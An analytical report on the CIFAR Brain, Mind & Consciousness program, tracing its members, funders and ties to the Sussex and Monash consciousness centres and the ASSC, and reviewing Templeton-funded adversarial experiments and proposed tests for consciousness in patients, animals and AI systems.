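# The CIFAR Brain, Mind and Consciousness program and its ties to consciousness research centres and funders

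## The organisations and the people they share

CIFAR, formerly the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit organisation that brings together researchers from different countries and disciplines to work on one question for years. Its Brain, Mind & Consciousness program began in 2014. The program's three co-directors are the neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex in England, the philosopher Tim Bayne of Monash University in Australia, and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University in Israel, who trained in both fields.

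Seth directs a consciousness centre at Sussex, and Bayne belongs to another at Monash. Program members hold four of the nine board seats at the field's scholarly society, and a charity that funds experiments on consciousness also pays for the program's winter school. The co-directors have also spoken and written about whether AI could be conscious. Judging whether the program and the organisations around it have shaped that discussion requires first knowing who belongs to each.

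Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. In a podcast interview, Chartable's *What distinguishes our consciousness from AI & machine learning*, Mudrik distinguished a thermostat, which only responds to the world, from a person, for whom "it feels like something to drink coffee".

Four families of theory come up often. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the intrinsic cause-and-effect structure of a physical system. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Predictive processing is a looser family of accounts that treat perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its inputs.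 A separate dispute concerns computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations in any material is enough for consciousness. People who accept this view have to take the idea of a conscious computer seriously, while biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on properties of living things, have much less reason to.

### The program and its backers

CIFAR runs no laboratories. Its researchers stay at their own universities, while CIFAR arranges meetings and gives them some money for research. Canada's industry department, ISED (2022), thought this arrangement was a likely reason for CIFAR's low overheads. Membership therefore ties a researcher to CIFAR without committing the researcher's employer to anything.

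The program came out of CIFAR's first Global Call for Ideas, a 2014 competition for new programs. Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, both of Western University in Ontario, directed it through its first term. *Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, a notice from Brain Canada, which also backed the program, gives the membership in those years as 22 researchers from 18 institutions in nine countries. Outside experts reviewed the program in the autumn of 2019. Farrow (2020) reports in *CIFAR completes review of four research programs* that CIFAR then renewed it and closed one of the other three programs under review. Farrow also describes a shift from broad exploration towards education, art, technology and policy, "with particular focus on artificial intelligence and virtual reality".

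Most public information about the program's early funding concerns one donor, the Azrieli Foundation, a Canadian philanthropy. In June 2016 it gave CIFAR $10 million, the largest gift CIFAR had ever received from a philanthropic foundation. The gift funded both the program, which carried the Azrieli name, and the Global Scholars, a new award for early-career researchers (CIFAR, *Azrieli Foundation makes landmark $10 million gift for advanced research*, 2016). How CIFAR split the money between them is not public. The program spent about $7.1 million from 2016 to 2021, more than any other CIFAR research program, according to ISED's expense tables. CIFAR was still using the Azrieli name in March 2020, but the program no longer carried it by September 2022, when Do (2022) announced a winter school in *Fresh perspectives on the science of consciousness*.

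The program's current funders are harder to identify. In July 2026, CIFAR's program page, *Brain, Mind & Consciousness*, listed only an "anonymous partner". That cannot be the full list of backers, because the Templeton World Charity Foundation publicly reports a grant for the program's work that runs until July 2027.

The same page lists the program's founding as "2014, 2026" and puts only 2020 under renewals. The second founding date is almost certainly a renewal entered in the wrong field. *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026) reported on 4 March 2026 that CIFAR's board had renewed six programs, including this one. Another of the six, Boundaries, Membership & Belonging, has the dates "2019, 2026" in CIFAR's *Research Programs*.

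According to Do, the renewed program aims to study consciousness in humans, other animals and "synthetic biological systems", and to develop clinical and computational markers for detecting it. The announcement includes AI as a contributing discipline, but Do does not list AI systems among the things to study. "Synthetic biological systems" sounds more like brain tissue grown in a dish than a chatbot, though the phrase is vague enough that it could be read to include AI systems.

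On the program's page, CIFAR presents extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality), not AI consciousness, as the path to societal impact. Fellows meet people from that industry to work out what makes an experience immersive and to build better ones, and they use the technology to study the brain and body. The page may lag behind what people discuss in meetings, and it calls Owen a co-director in one place and a fellow in another. Still, nothing in CIFAR's description suggests that the program's leaders have anything to say about conscious machines.

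### Two centres, a society and a foundation

The Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science (the Sussex centre) opened on 21 April 2010 as the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science (University of Sussex, *A decade of consciousness science at Sussex*, 2020). The Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation provided the founding money. An article in the student newspaper, *Sussex fail to rule out further Sackler funding* (Wright, 2019), gave the reported sum as £4 million and recalled the accusation that the family's company, Purdue Pharma, had triggered the American opioid crisis by promoting the painkiller OxyContin. The centre's name changed between late 2021, when Sussex was still recruiting under the Sackler name (University of Sussex, *Research Fellow in Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2021), and 16 October 2024, when the centre held a launch under its present name as one of twelve new Centres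 of Excellence (University of Sussex, *Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science launch event*). A European Research Council grant pays for four of the five research posts listed in University of Sussex's *2 postdoc and 3 PhD positions available at Sussex*, and the centre pays for the fifth.

The Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies (the Monash centre) is younger and has a broader brief. It started in 2021 with a donation from Martin and Loreto Hosking's Three Springs Foundation. Its director, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, wrote in its *2024–2025 Annual Report* that almost none of the centre's important work would have happened without that gift. The centre has about 25 active members, who do research and teach mindfulness and contemplative practice to students and workplaces. Hohwy also named AI as one of two challenges for the centre's next phase, and placed the question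 of whether AI systems are conscious near the top of it. On paper, AI consciousness is a more explicit goal of the Monash centre than of the CIFAR program.

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) is the field's scholarly society. It dates from 1994, held its first conference in Claremont, California, in 1997 and has met every year since, according to ASSC's *About Us*. Its official journal since 2015 has been *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, published by Oxford University Press. Seth was the journal's founding editor-in-chief from 2014 to 2024. Wheeler Centre's *Jakob Hohwy*, a speaker's biography from the Monash centre's early days, lists Hohwy as deputy editor. For some years, then, the heads of the two centres were the journal's two senior editors. Editors have real power over what a field reads, but they share decisions with referees and other editors, and the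 titles alone don't show how either man used that power.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (the Templeton foundation, which is separate from the better-known John Templeton Foundation) funds adversarial collaborations under a priority called Accelerating Research on Consciousness. In these studies, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on the experiments and on what each theory predicts. Mudrik co-leads one of them, according to Cogitate's *Liad Mudrik*.

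### Who sits where

Seth has the most ties. He became a fellow of the program in 2016. Sussex announced his promotion to co-director in January 2020 (Vowles, 2020, *Neuroscientist named co-director with leading consciousness research program*). CIFAR announced it in March, adding that he was taking Goodale's place beside Owen (Rutka, 2020, *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness*). Seth's website also says that he chaired ASSC's 2012 conference and was an ASSC "member at large", an elected board seat, from 2014 to 2022 (*About me*). ASSC's *Past Leadership* omits that term, but none of the dated board terms it lists ends after 2018, so the list is probably incomplete.

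Seth had chaired the conference, joined the board and started the journal before he joined the program, so CIFAR recruited someone who was already near the centre of the field.

Bayne and Adeel Razi connect the program to Monash. Bayne is a co-director of the program and a member of the Monash centre's core team. Razi, a Monash neuroscientist and member of the centre, was a Global Scholar from 2021 to 2023, so his link has lapsed, though CIFAR keeps past scholars on its roster. Hohwy is not on the roster, and his closest connection is through other people. CIFAR's *Tim Bayne* lists a 2016 paper that Bayne wrote with Hohwy and Owen.

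Mudrik, the third co-director, held that title by the end of 2025, according to CIFAR's *Liad Mudrik*. She sits on ASSC's board until 2027 and chairs its committee on building the research community. ASSC's *Election Results* lists Owen as co-leader of the program from 2014 to 2025. He is now a fellow of the program and ASSC's president-elect. The table lists these four, the other members with a record at ASSC, and Razi.

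| Member | Role in the program | Base | ASSC office or prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil Seth | Fellow from 2016, co-director since 2020 | Sussex centre (director) | Student committee 2010–2013; conference chair 2012; member at large 2014–2022 |
| Tim Bayne | Co-director | Monash centre | Conference committee 2004–2006; journal committee 2006–2007 |
| Liad Mudrik | Co-director | Tel Aviv University | Member at large 2024–2027 |
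| Adeel Razi | Global Scholar 2021–2023 | Monash centre | None found |
| Adrian Owen | Co-director 2014–2025, now fellow | Western University | President-elect, to serve in 2027 |
| Steve Fleming | Fellow | University College London | William James Prize 2012; executive director 2014–2019; member at large 2026–2029 |
| Megan Peters | Global Scholar 2019–2021, now fellow | University College London | Member at large 2022–2028 |
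| Axel Cleeremans | Fellow | Université Libre de Bruxelles | President 2021; board member for most of 1999–2018 |
| Catherine Tallon-Baudry | Fellow | École normale supérieure | President 2017 |
| Robert Kentridge | Fellow | Durham University | Membership committee 2004–2006 |
| Stanislas Dehaene | Advisor | INSERM-CEA, France | President 2005 |
| Melvyn Goodale | Co-director until 2020, now chair of the advisory committee | Western University | President 1999 |

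The July 2026 roster has 19 people, excluding Global Scholars whose terms have ended. They are three co-directors, twelve other fellows and four advisors. Eleven of the 19 have held an office or committee seat at ASSC. Four of the society's 29 presidents so far are on the roster, and Owen will be the fifth person on it to hold the post.

Those numbers are high, but most of the dates are evidence against the program having taken over the society. Goodale and Dehaene were presidents long before the program existed, and Bayne and Kentridge did their first committee work a decade before it. CIFAR's reviewers judge a program partly on the excellence of its team, and ASSC's members elect people whose work they know. In a field this small, both groups will often favour the same people without coordinating.

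In a few cases the CIFAR role came first. Peters held a CIFAR award before joining the ASSC board. ASSC's election notice lists the CIFAR post first among Owen's former positions, so it served at least as a credential. The ASSC board proposes a single candidate for president, whom the members then approve. If Owen's election followed the usual December timetable, Mudrik and Peters were both on the board that proposed him. The rosters don't show how they voted or whether anyone disagreed.

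A roster shows that people had regular occasions to meet and, in CIFAR's case, some shared money. It is not evidence that they agree or that any of them changed another's mind. It can also leave out ties. For example, the Monash centre has links to ASSC that don't run through the program. Nao Tsuchiya, a member of the centre, served on the society's board from 2013 to 2016. Jennifer Windt, on the centre's core team, won ASSC's William James Prize for early-career researchers in 2018. Thomas Metzinger, who helped to form ASSC's first executive board, advises the centre.

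### Agreements between the institutions

No known formal agreement or grant links CIFAR to the University of Sussex, Monash University or ASSC. This is weak evidence that none exists, since universities do not publish every contract they sign. CIFAR's program page lists Sussex and Monash only as places where members work. Seth lists CIFAR among the funders of his work, so some CIFAR money does reach research at Sussex, but it supports one scientist.

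According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR's Brain Mind & Consciousness Program*, the foundation awarded CIFAR $1,091,815 for August 2022 to July 2027, mainly to run five winter schools. The grant's director is Kate Geddie, CIFAR's head of research, so this tie, unlike the others, is between two organisations and does not depend on a personal connection to a laboratory. The grant comes to roughly $218,000 a year, compared with the program's spending of about $1.2 million a year between 2016 and 2021.

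The winter school predates the foundation's grant. Patel (2018), in *Winter school in Neuroscience of Consciousness*, invited applications for the second annual school, in Quebec that December. Under the grant, each school takes about 40 postdoctoral researchers and senior graduate students for four days. Owen and Seth, then the co-directors, were to select participants with the program's Global Scholars, and fellows were to share the lecturing with invited speakers. One school, advertised in a notice that the University of Cape Town circulated, had the theme "Why Consciousness Matters", and its first topic was whether consciousness matters for ascribing moral status to others.

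Five schools of that size amount to about 200 places for people at the start of their careers. If the program has influenced how the field thinks, it seems more likely to have done so through these schools than through board seats. Testing this would require a study of where the students went and what they now believe.

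## The Templeton-funded experiments and who took part

Theories of consciousness have mostly developed in parallel, each with its own supporters and favourable results. Mudrik's team at Tel Aviv University tried to measure this problem by classifying 412 experiments from 365 papers that referred to four leading theories, and put the results online as the ConTraSt database. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that a theory's support often depends heavily on the experimenter's choice of method, which suggests confirmation bias.

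The ConTraSt database is also a small tie between the program and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. CIFAR presents it as one of the program's two research highlights. The foundation gave Mudrik $232,967 to develop it into a hub for the whole field from December 2022 to December 2023, according to the foundation's *Developing The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) Community Hub*.

The foundation has put far more money into getting rival theorists to design experiments together. It has committed $30 million to an initiative called Accelerating Research on Consciousness, mainly for up to five large adversarial collaborations. In a paper of the same name, the officer who designed these collaborations recounts launching them in 2018 and managing them until July 2022.

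### From workshop to experiment

Each project begins with a workshop, where theorists, experimenters and philosophers look for an experiment for which the rival theories predict different outcomes. If they find one, they apply for a grant. The theorists then commit to their predictions and to which results would count against their theories. The researchers preregister these commitments and the planned analyses, depositing them before the main analysis begins so that nobody can adjust a prediction to fit the data. Laboratories without a stake in the outcome are supposed to collect the data. Finally, the researchers check the findings on fresh data or in a second laboratory.

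In practice the neutrality is incomplete. The team behind the first project, COGITATE, says it kept the theories' supporters away from data collection and analysis. But the contributions list in ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* names Melanie Boly of the University of Wisconsin as both a proponent of integrated information theory and a lead investigator at a site that recorded from patients' brains. In a later project, INTREPID, theorists' own universities run some of the main experiments, and other laboratories repeat them as a safeguard.

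Templeton World Charity Foundation has published the guest lists of six planning workshops in its *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* initiative. The table compares them with the CIFAR program's July 2026 roster.

| Workshop | Theories | People now on the program's roster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, March 2018 | Integrated information, global workspace, higher-order | Mudrik, Lucia Melloni, Dehaene | COGITATE, funded May 2019 |
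| Allen Institute, October 2019 | Integrated information and global workspace, in animals | Melloni | Funded December 2021 |
| New York University, October 2019 | First-order and higher-order | Melloni, Peters | Funded November 2020 |
| University of Arizona, January 2020 | Integrated information and orchestrated objective reduction | None | No suitable experiment found |
| University of Amsterdam, May 2020 | Integrated information and predictive processing | Seth, Melloni | INTREPID, funded March 2021 |
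| University College London, May and August 2021 | Four higher-order theories | Cleeremans, Fleming, Peters | Funded December 2023 |

The lists contain 105 entries, counting people once for each time they attended. Eleven entries are for people now on the roster, but this probably overstates the program's presence at the time. CIFAR does not give joining dates for Mudrik, Melloni, Dehaene, Fleming or Cleeremans, so some of them may have joined later, perhaps partly because of this work. Only three entries are certainly for people who already belonged to the program. Two are for Peters, then a Global Scholar, and one is for Seth, by then a co-director.

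Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum and now a fellow of the program, went to four workshops. So did Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory and is not on the program's roster. Owen, Goodale and Bayne are not on any of the guest lists. The organisers seem to have been trying to gather the main theorists and some good experimenters, several of whom CIFAR also wanted.

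Monash is linked to the initiative through Hohwy and Nao Tsuchiya, who both attended the Amsterdam workshop before the Monash centre existed. Neither belongs to the CIFAR program.

### COGITATE

COGITATE tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Mudrik, Melloni and Michael Pitts of Reed College led it and raised the money. Dehaene represented workspace theory, while Tononi, Boly and the neuroscientist Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. Eleven institutions took part, and neither Sussex nor Monash was among them.

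The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for two target images. All the images were easy to see, which made it harder to attribute a missing brain signal to a faint stimulus. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields of another 102 participants' brains with magnetoencephalography. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls.

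The theories differed first on where in the brain the content of an experience should show up. Integrated information theory predicts the back of the cortex, while workspace theory requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to carry it too. Ferrante and colleagues trained software to identify from brain activity what a person was looking at. In the electrode recordings, it distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using the back of the brain and about 70% using the front, which was consistent with both theories. The software could also identify which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not reliably from activity at the front. People plainly saw which way the faces were turned, so proponents of workspace theory have to explain why the prefrontal cortex did not seem to contain that information.

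The second disagreement was about how long activity should last. Integrated information theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image does. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity, or "ignition", when the image appears and another when it vanishes. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 tracked how long the image stayed on the screen. Integrated information theory therefore passed the preregistered test, though information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Many of them responded strongly when an image appeared, so insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst.

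The third test concerned communication between brain areas. Integrated information theory predicts sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, while workspace theory predicts a brief link between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered measure supported neither prediction. A second, exploratory measure did find the brief link in the electrode data. Only 12 electrodes sat in the early visual areas relevant to integrated information theory's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues nevertheless treat the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, because their study tested the prediction better than any before it. The absence of a second burst seems better established than the missing synchrony, since the electrode coverage for it was much better.

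Neither failure refutes a theory. The experiment tested claims about how the human brain implements each theory, and a theorist can revise those claims while keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core. Because a machine has no cortex, the core is the part that would matter for it.

The team presented early results at ASSC's 2022 meeting in Amsterdam and announced the results in June 2023 at the society's 26th meeting, in New York. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) likens the announcement to that of a sporting result. At the same event, Koch settled a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, who had wagered in 1998 that science would not find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. *Nature* published the full paper on 30 April 2025.

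The *Nature* paper does not list CIFAR as an affiliation for Mudrik, Melloni or Dehaene. Members sometimes name the program on their papers. For instance, Seth lists it beside the Sussex centre on Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*. The omission is therefore some evidence that COGITATE was not program work, even though one of the program's current co-directors helped run it.

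The other two co-directors explained the results to the public. In *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025), Seth wrote that neither theory had won or lost, and that the project's most lasting value might be as an example of how to do such a study. In *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* (2025), Bayne recalled that he and Seth had listed 22 brain-based theories in 2022, and that a looser count two years later had passed 200. By either count, even a decisive result would have ruled out only a small share of the theories.

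In COGITATE's second experiment, people play a video game while faces and other images appear in the background. Players notice some images and miss others, so the researchers can compare brain activity in the two cases. The first experiment did not allow this comparison because its participants saw every image. The team was still analysing data from the second experiment in 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*.

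Mudrik told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the work might help people understand "which systems or organisms are conscious and which are not", but that its most immediate importance was for evaluating the two theories. The foundation's article *COGITATE* (2025) goes a little further, suggesting that the research could inform debates about AI systems.

### INTREPID and the higher-order project

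INTREPID, the project that involves both Sussex and Monash, tests integrated information theory against two versions of predictive processing. Under the first, active inference, consciousness requires some active sampling of the world, such as moving the eyes or shifting attention. Under the second, neurorepresentationalism, the brain's best guesses about its inputs are enough, even without action. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory*, the foundation awarded the University of Amsterdam $3,854,199 for the project, to run from March 2022 to February 2025.

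Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)* (2025) describes three experiments. The first tests one of integrated information theory's odder claims, that neurons contribute to experience even when they are not firing. The theory implies this because an inactive neuron is still part of the system's cause-and-effect structure. Researchers in Amsterdam use light to switch off groups of genetically modified neurons in mice during a visual task. If the theory is right, disabling neurons that were already inactive should change what the mice perceive, whereas on both rival accounts only active neurons matter.

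The second experiment, at Glasgow and Wisconsin, examines how people perceive space around the natural blind spot in each eye and around blind areas caused by brain damage. Integrated information theory implies that altered connections between neurons should distort the space a person perceives.

Hohwy leads the third experiment, at Monash. Participants look at images that a visual illusion makes disappear from awareness, and the researchers test whether the images return sooner when people look actively than when they view passively. If active inference is correct, action should make a difference. A laboratory in Jena, Germany, is to repeat the experiment.

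Sussex's part is much smaller. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* lists Seth on the advisory board with Melloni, Tsuchiya and three others. He described himself in Nautilus as "marginally involved", which seems accurate because he advises on experiments that other people run.

In the same article, from April 2025, Seth told readers to expect results soon. As of December 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published findings from any of the three main experiments. Its publications include study protocols, some side studies and a joint review by the theorists. That review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), still treated the key hypotheses as yet to be tested. It also proposed a way to combine the results into a single measure of support for each theory. COGITATE lacked such a measure, which Ferrante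 and colleagues say the field urgently needs.

The higher-order project has the strongest connection to the program's current membership. Fleming directs it from University College London, and Cleeremans co-directs it from Brussels. It compares variants of higher-order theory, including each director's own. The project started in the summer of 2024, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS Empirical Tests of Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness Is Accelerating Research*.

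People now on the roster therefore lead or co-lead two of the five large projects, but they are much less involved in some of the others. For example, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out the plan for the animal version of COGITATE, and none of its 21 authors belongs to the program.

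### The pseudoscience dispute

In September 2023, three months after the New York announcement, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage had presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, although the experiments had not tested its core claims. They also objected to what it implies about the consciousness of very simple systems. In its own article on INTREPID, the foundation acknowledges that the theory might allow rudimentary consciousness in something like a weather pattern.

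At least four people on the program's current roster were among the letter's lead authors: Fleming, Goodale, Owen and Peters. Owen was co-directing the program with Seth at the time. But Seth and the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín later argued that the charge was unwarranted, though they also criticised the defence offered by the theory's supporters. Seth thought the quarrel showed the value of testing such ambitious theories.

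The critics were right that COGITATE did not directly test the core claims, as its own team concedes. But it did not directly test workspace theory's core claims either, and the critics did not call that theory pseudoscience in their letter. When a theory's supporters agree in advance on what would count against it, and it then publicly fails one of those tests, the process is more like science than the label suggests.

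Two serving co-directors took opposite sides in the dispute, which is good evidence that CIFAR's meetings had not produced a shared position on integrated information theory. The foundation does not seem to have demanded loyalty either, since it funded Fleming's project three months after the letter appeared.

In October 2026 Goodale and Owen, the program's two founding directors, published a paper in the journal *Neuron* arguing that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that their working title was much ruder. The program's current members have spent years testing these theories with Templeton money.

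### Smaller grants, and money for the program itself

The foundation also pays for smaller studies. In July 2022 it announced eight grants of about $230,000 each. Michael Cohen of Amherst College, then a Global Scholar in the program, co-directed one of the funded projects with Pitts, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation (2022).

The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, ran another scheme with the foundation's money and in collaboration with ASSC. It funded Registered Reports, a type of paper that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers collect any data. This removes the incentive to hunt for a positive result, because the journal has already promised to publish whatever they find. The organisers expected to make 40 to 50 awards, most of $15,000 to $20,000 and none above $50,000.

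Peters was one of five ASSC experts who could check whether applications were about consciousness. Her biography in the Center for Open Science's *Funding Consciousness Research with Registered Reports* lists the Templeton initiative and CIFAR among her funders. Her influence over the awards was probably modest, since the journals judged the science and the Center for Open Science handled the budgets.

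The foundation has also funded the CIFAR program directly at least twice. Before the current winter-school grant, it gave CIFAR $203,000 for July 2020 to March 2022, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *CIFAR Winter School in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*. The two grants total about $1.29 million, a third of what INTREPID received. Both cover the program's general activities as well as the school, but neither description mentions any of the adversarial collaborations.

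Five of the six planning workshops took place before the first of these grants began, so the grants are very unlikely to explain why members attended those five. The workshops could instead have influenced the grants by making the foundation more familiar with people at CIFAR, but no public document shows whether they did.

The two groups overlap more now than they did then. CIFAR scheduled the latest winter school for 3 to 5 December 2026 in Nairobi, with Bayne, Mudrik, Seth, Peters, Melloni, Cleeremans and Fleming as organisers. All except Bayne had attended at least one of the foundation's planning workshops.

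## Papers that members wrote together on testing for consciousness

The 22 theories that Bayne recalled in 2025 come from *Theories of consciousness*, a review he and Seth published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2022. The review links Sussex and Monash only through its two authors. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth recount in *Consciousness science* (2025) that Bayne and Seth wanted theories to become more precise, easier to test and able to explain more aspects of consciousness.

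Having so many theories makes it hard to tell whether a particular patient, octopus or chatbot is conscious. Researchers can't just apply the best theory, because they don't agree on which one that is, and the theories give different answers in hard cases. Three years after the review, Mudrik, Fleming, Seth and others (2025) still saw "no clear path towards a unified account".

### A framework for tests

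In 2024 a larger group, including Bayne and Seth, published *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, on how to test for consciousness without a settled theory. They use the term "C-test" for any procedure meant to show whether a given system is conscious. All 13 authors, including Mudrik, Owen, Fleming, Peters, Cleeremans and Razi, list the program as an affiliation. They thank it for its support but don't say what form that took. Unlike COGITATE's main paper, this one is plainly program work, and the best evidence so far that members do more than attend the same meetings. Seth also lists the Sussex centre. Bayne and Razi list other parts of Monash rather than the Monash centre, so the centre is connected to the paper only through them.

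The framework describes a C-test along four dimensions. The target population is the kind of system the test is for. Specificity is how rarely the test passes something that is not conscious, and sensitivity is how reliably it detects something that is. Rational confidence is how good our reasons are for trusting the estimates of specificity and sensitivity.

The command-following test, which Owen and others introduced in 2006, shows why the population matters. Researchers ask an unresponsive patient in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. In healthy people, these two tasks activate different brain areas. A patient whose brain responds similarly has probably understood the request and acted on it, which is good evidence of consciousness. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a patient is unconscious, because a conscious patient might not hear or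 understand the instruction.

A chatbot also follows commands, but its developers trained it to do so. Bayne and colleagues think command following would be a sensitive test for such systems but not a specific one. Passing multiplies the odds that a patient or chatbot is conscious by the test's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. If, for illustration, 40% of conscious patients and 1% of unconscious ones pass, passing makes the odds 40 times higher. If 99% of chatbots would pass whether or not they were conscious, passing doesn't change the odds.

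One recognised marker of consciousness in adults is the global effect, a brain response to a break in a longer pattern of sounds. According to *Babies, bees and bots* in The Transmitter, this marker might not work in infants, and finding it in an AI system would provide "little to no evidence" of consciousness.

### How to validate a test

Estimating a test's error rates normally requires knowing the right answer for some cases, but outside a narrow group of humans, nobody knows who or what is conscious. Bayne and colleagues consider three ways around this problem.

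Redeployment means arguing that a new test is a variant of one that people already accept. Doctors treat a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, so they can reasonably treat a patient who imagines playing tennis on request the same way. But this argument only works within the population for which the original test is already accepted. It also assumes that existing practice is sound.

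Theory-based validation uses a theory of consciousness to explain why a test should work. For example, global workspace theory gives a reason to take the global effect seriously. Bayne and colleagues raise three objections to this strategy. Researchers don't agree on a theory, and the number of theories seems to be growing. Most theories describe adult human brains, and it is often unclear how to apply them to anything else. The strategy also risks circularity, because support for a theory depends on whether it classifies cases correctly, and checking that seems to require C-tests.

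Their preferred option, the iterative natural kind strategy, assumes that consciousness is a natural kind, a category that reflects a real grouping in nature, as gold does. They compare the strategy to the history of the thermometer. People began with rough judgements of hot and cold and used them to build instruments. The instruments proved more consistent than the judgements, so people now use thermometers to correct their sense of temperature. Most of the original judgements still hold, including the judgement that boiling water is hotter than ice.

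To check tests for consciousness, researchers would first give several of them to people who can report their experiences. If the tests agree, researchers can trust them more. They would then try the tests on neighbouring groups, such as sedated people, brain-injured patients or infants, add tests suited to those groups, and see which ones still agree. A test that stops agreeing with the rest becomes less credible, possibly even for the first group. Researchers would then repeat the process with a group less like healthy adults.

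AI comes late in this sequence because our ordinary signs of consciousness become less trustworthy as systems become less like us. A person's description of pain is strong evidence that they feel it, but the same words from a language model are much weaker evidence because the model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain. Bayne and colleagues want the human cases to keep a certain priority, though they don't insist on finishing the work on humans and animals before anyone tests an AI system.

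The comparison with thermometers seems weaker for AI than for patients. Instrument makers could extend the temperature scale gradually, checking each new instrument against an older one where their ranges overlapped. It is hard to think of a similar series of steps between a human brain and a language model.

Bayne and colleagues also discuss the worry that their strategy is too human-centred, since tests developed on humans might miss consciousness in machines if its underlying nature were different. They reply that there is no evidence yet that consciousness comes in several natural kinds. This doesn't help much with AI, because if the tests would miss an unfamiliar kind of consciousness, we would lack evidence of it even if it existed. Their more encouraging evidence is that measures of the complexity of brain activity track consciousness well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma. But these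 are all states of human brains, so this success supports the early steps of the strategy much more than the late ones.

### Humans first or animals first

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch accept the iterative strategy but think Bayne and colleagues start it in the wrong place. The strategy depends on finding out which tests agree, and animals can be tested in many ways, across many species and stages of life. Brown and colleagues list five groups of tests, which cover special forms of learning, combining feelings with other information to make decisions, mental simulation, monitoring one's own knowledge, and dreamlike sleep, whose signs in octopuses include changes in skin colour.

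Bayne and colleagues had left out nearly all of these tests. They had also published a chart of which tests might suit which populations, and Brown and colleagues found some of its ratings baffling. One test stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures the complexity of the response. The chart rated it as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds, which does look strange because birds have brains that could be stimulated.

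Bayne and colleagues write that AI is further from the human case than our close animal relatives are, so Brown and colleagues go too far when they read the chart as implying that researchers should investigate AI before animals. But the omission of the animal tests is a serious gap. New tests are still best checked on people who can report what they experienced, which no other subjects can do. After that, it is hard to see why researchers should test human fetuses before animals, since fetuses can do far less and are much harder to study.

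Negro and Mudrik come somewhat closer to the critics' position in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, a chapter for a volume that Melloni is co-editing. Four of the 13 tests in their table are for animals. In one, an animal must decide whether food is worth the discomfort of a heated dispenser. In another, researchers check whether an animal responds in opposite ways to a cue it can see and one shown too faintly or briefly for it to notice.

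Negro and Mudrik also set a more modest goal for C-tests. A pass should raise our confidence that a system is conscious, but it could always be misleading. Their version of the iterative strategy weighs the results of several tests to estimate the probability that a system is conscious. They argue that a test can become credible independently of the theory that inspired it. The magnetic-pulse test came out of integrated information theory, but it predicts patients' recovery so accurately that people who reject the theory can still use it. AI has no obvious equivalent of a patient's recovery, so it would be hard to build trust in a test for AI this way.

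Their table lists three tests for AI, two of which are hypothetical. In one, experimenters would train a system on data that never mentions consciousness and see whether it began to speculate about it anyway. In the other, they would replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask whether anything was missing from the person's experience. The third test, a list of indicators that other researchers had drawn from existing theories, is the only one that anybody can use now.

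### Indicators for AI

That list comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report whose 19 authors include Fleming, Mudrik and Peters. Fellowships from the program supported all three, and Bayne took part in the preparatory discussions. The project began outside CIFAR, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it to Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, who planned and led it. Two funders from the effective altruism movement paid for the workshops, and the Templeton foundation supported two other authors. CIFAR therefore helped to fund some of the researchers who wrote the report, but it played a much smaller role than in the C-test paper.

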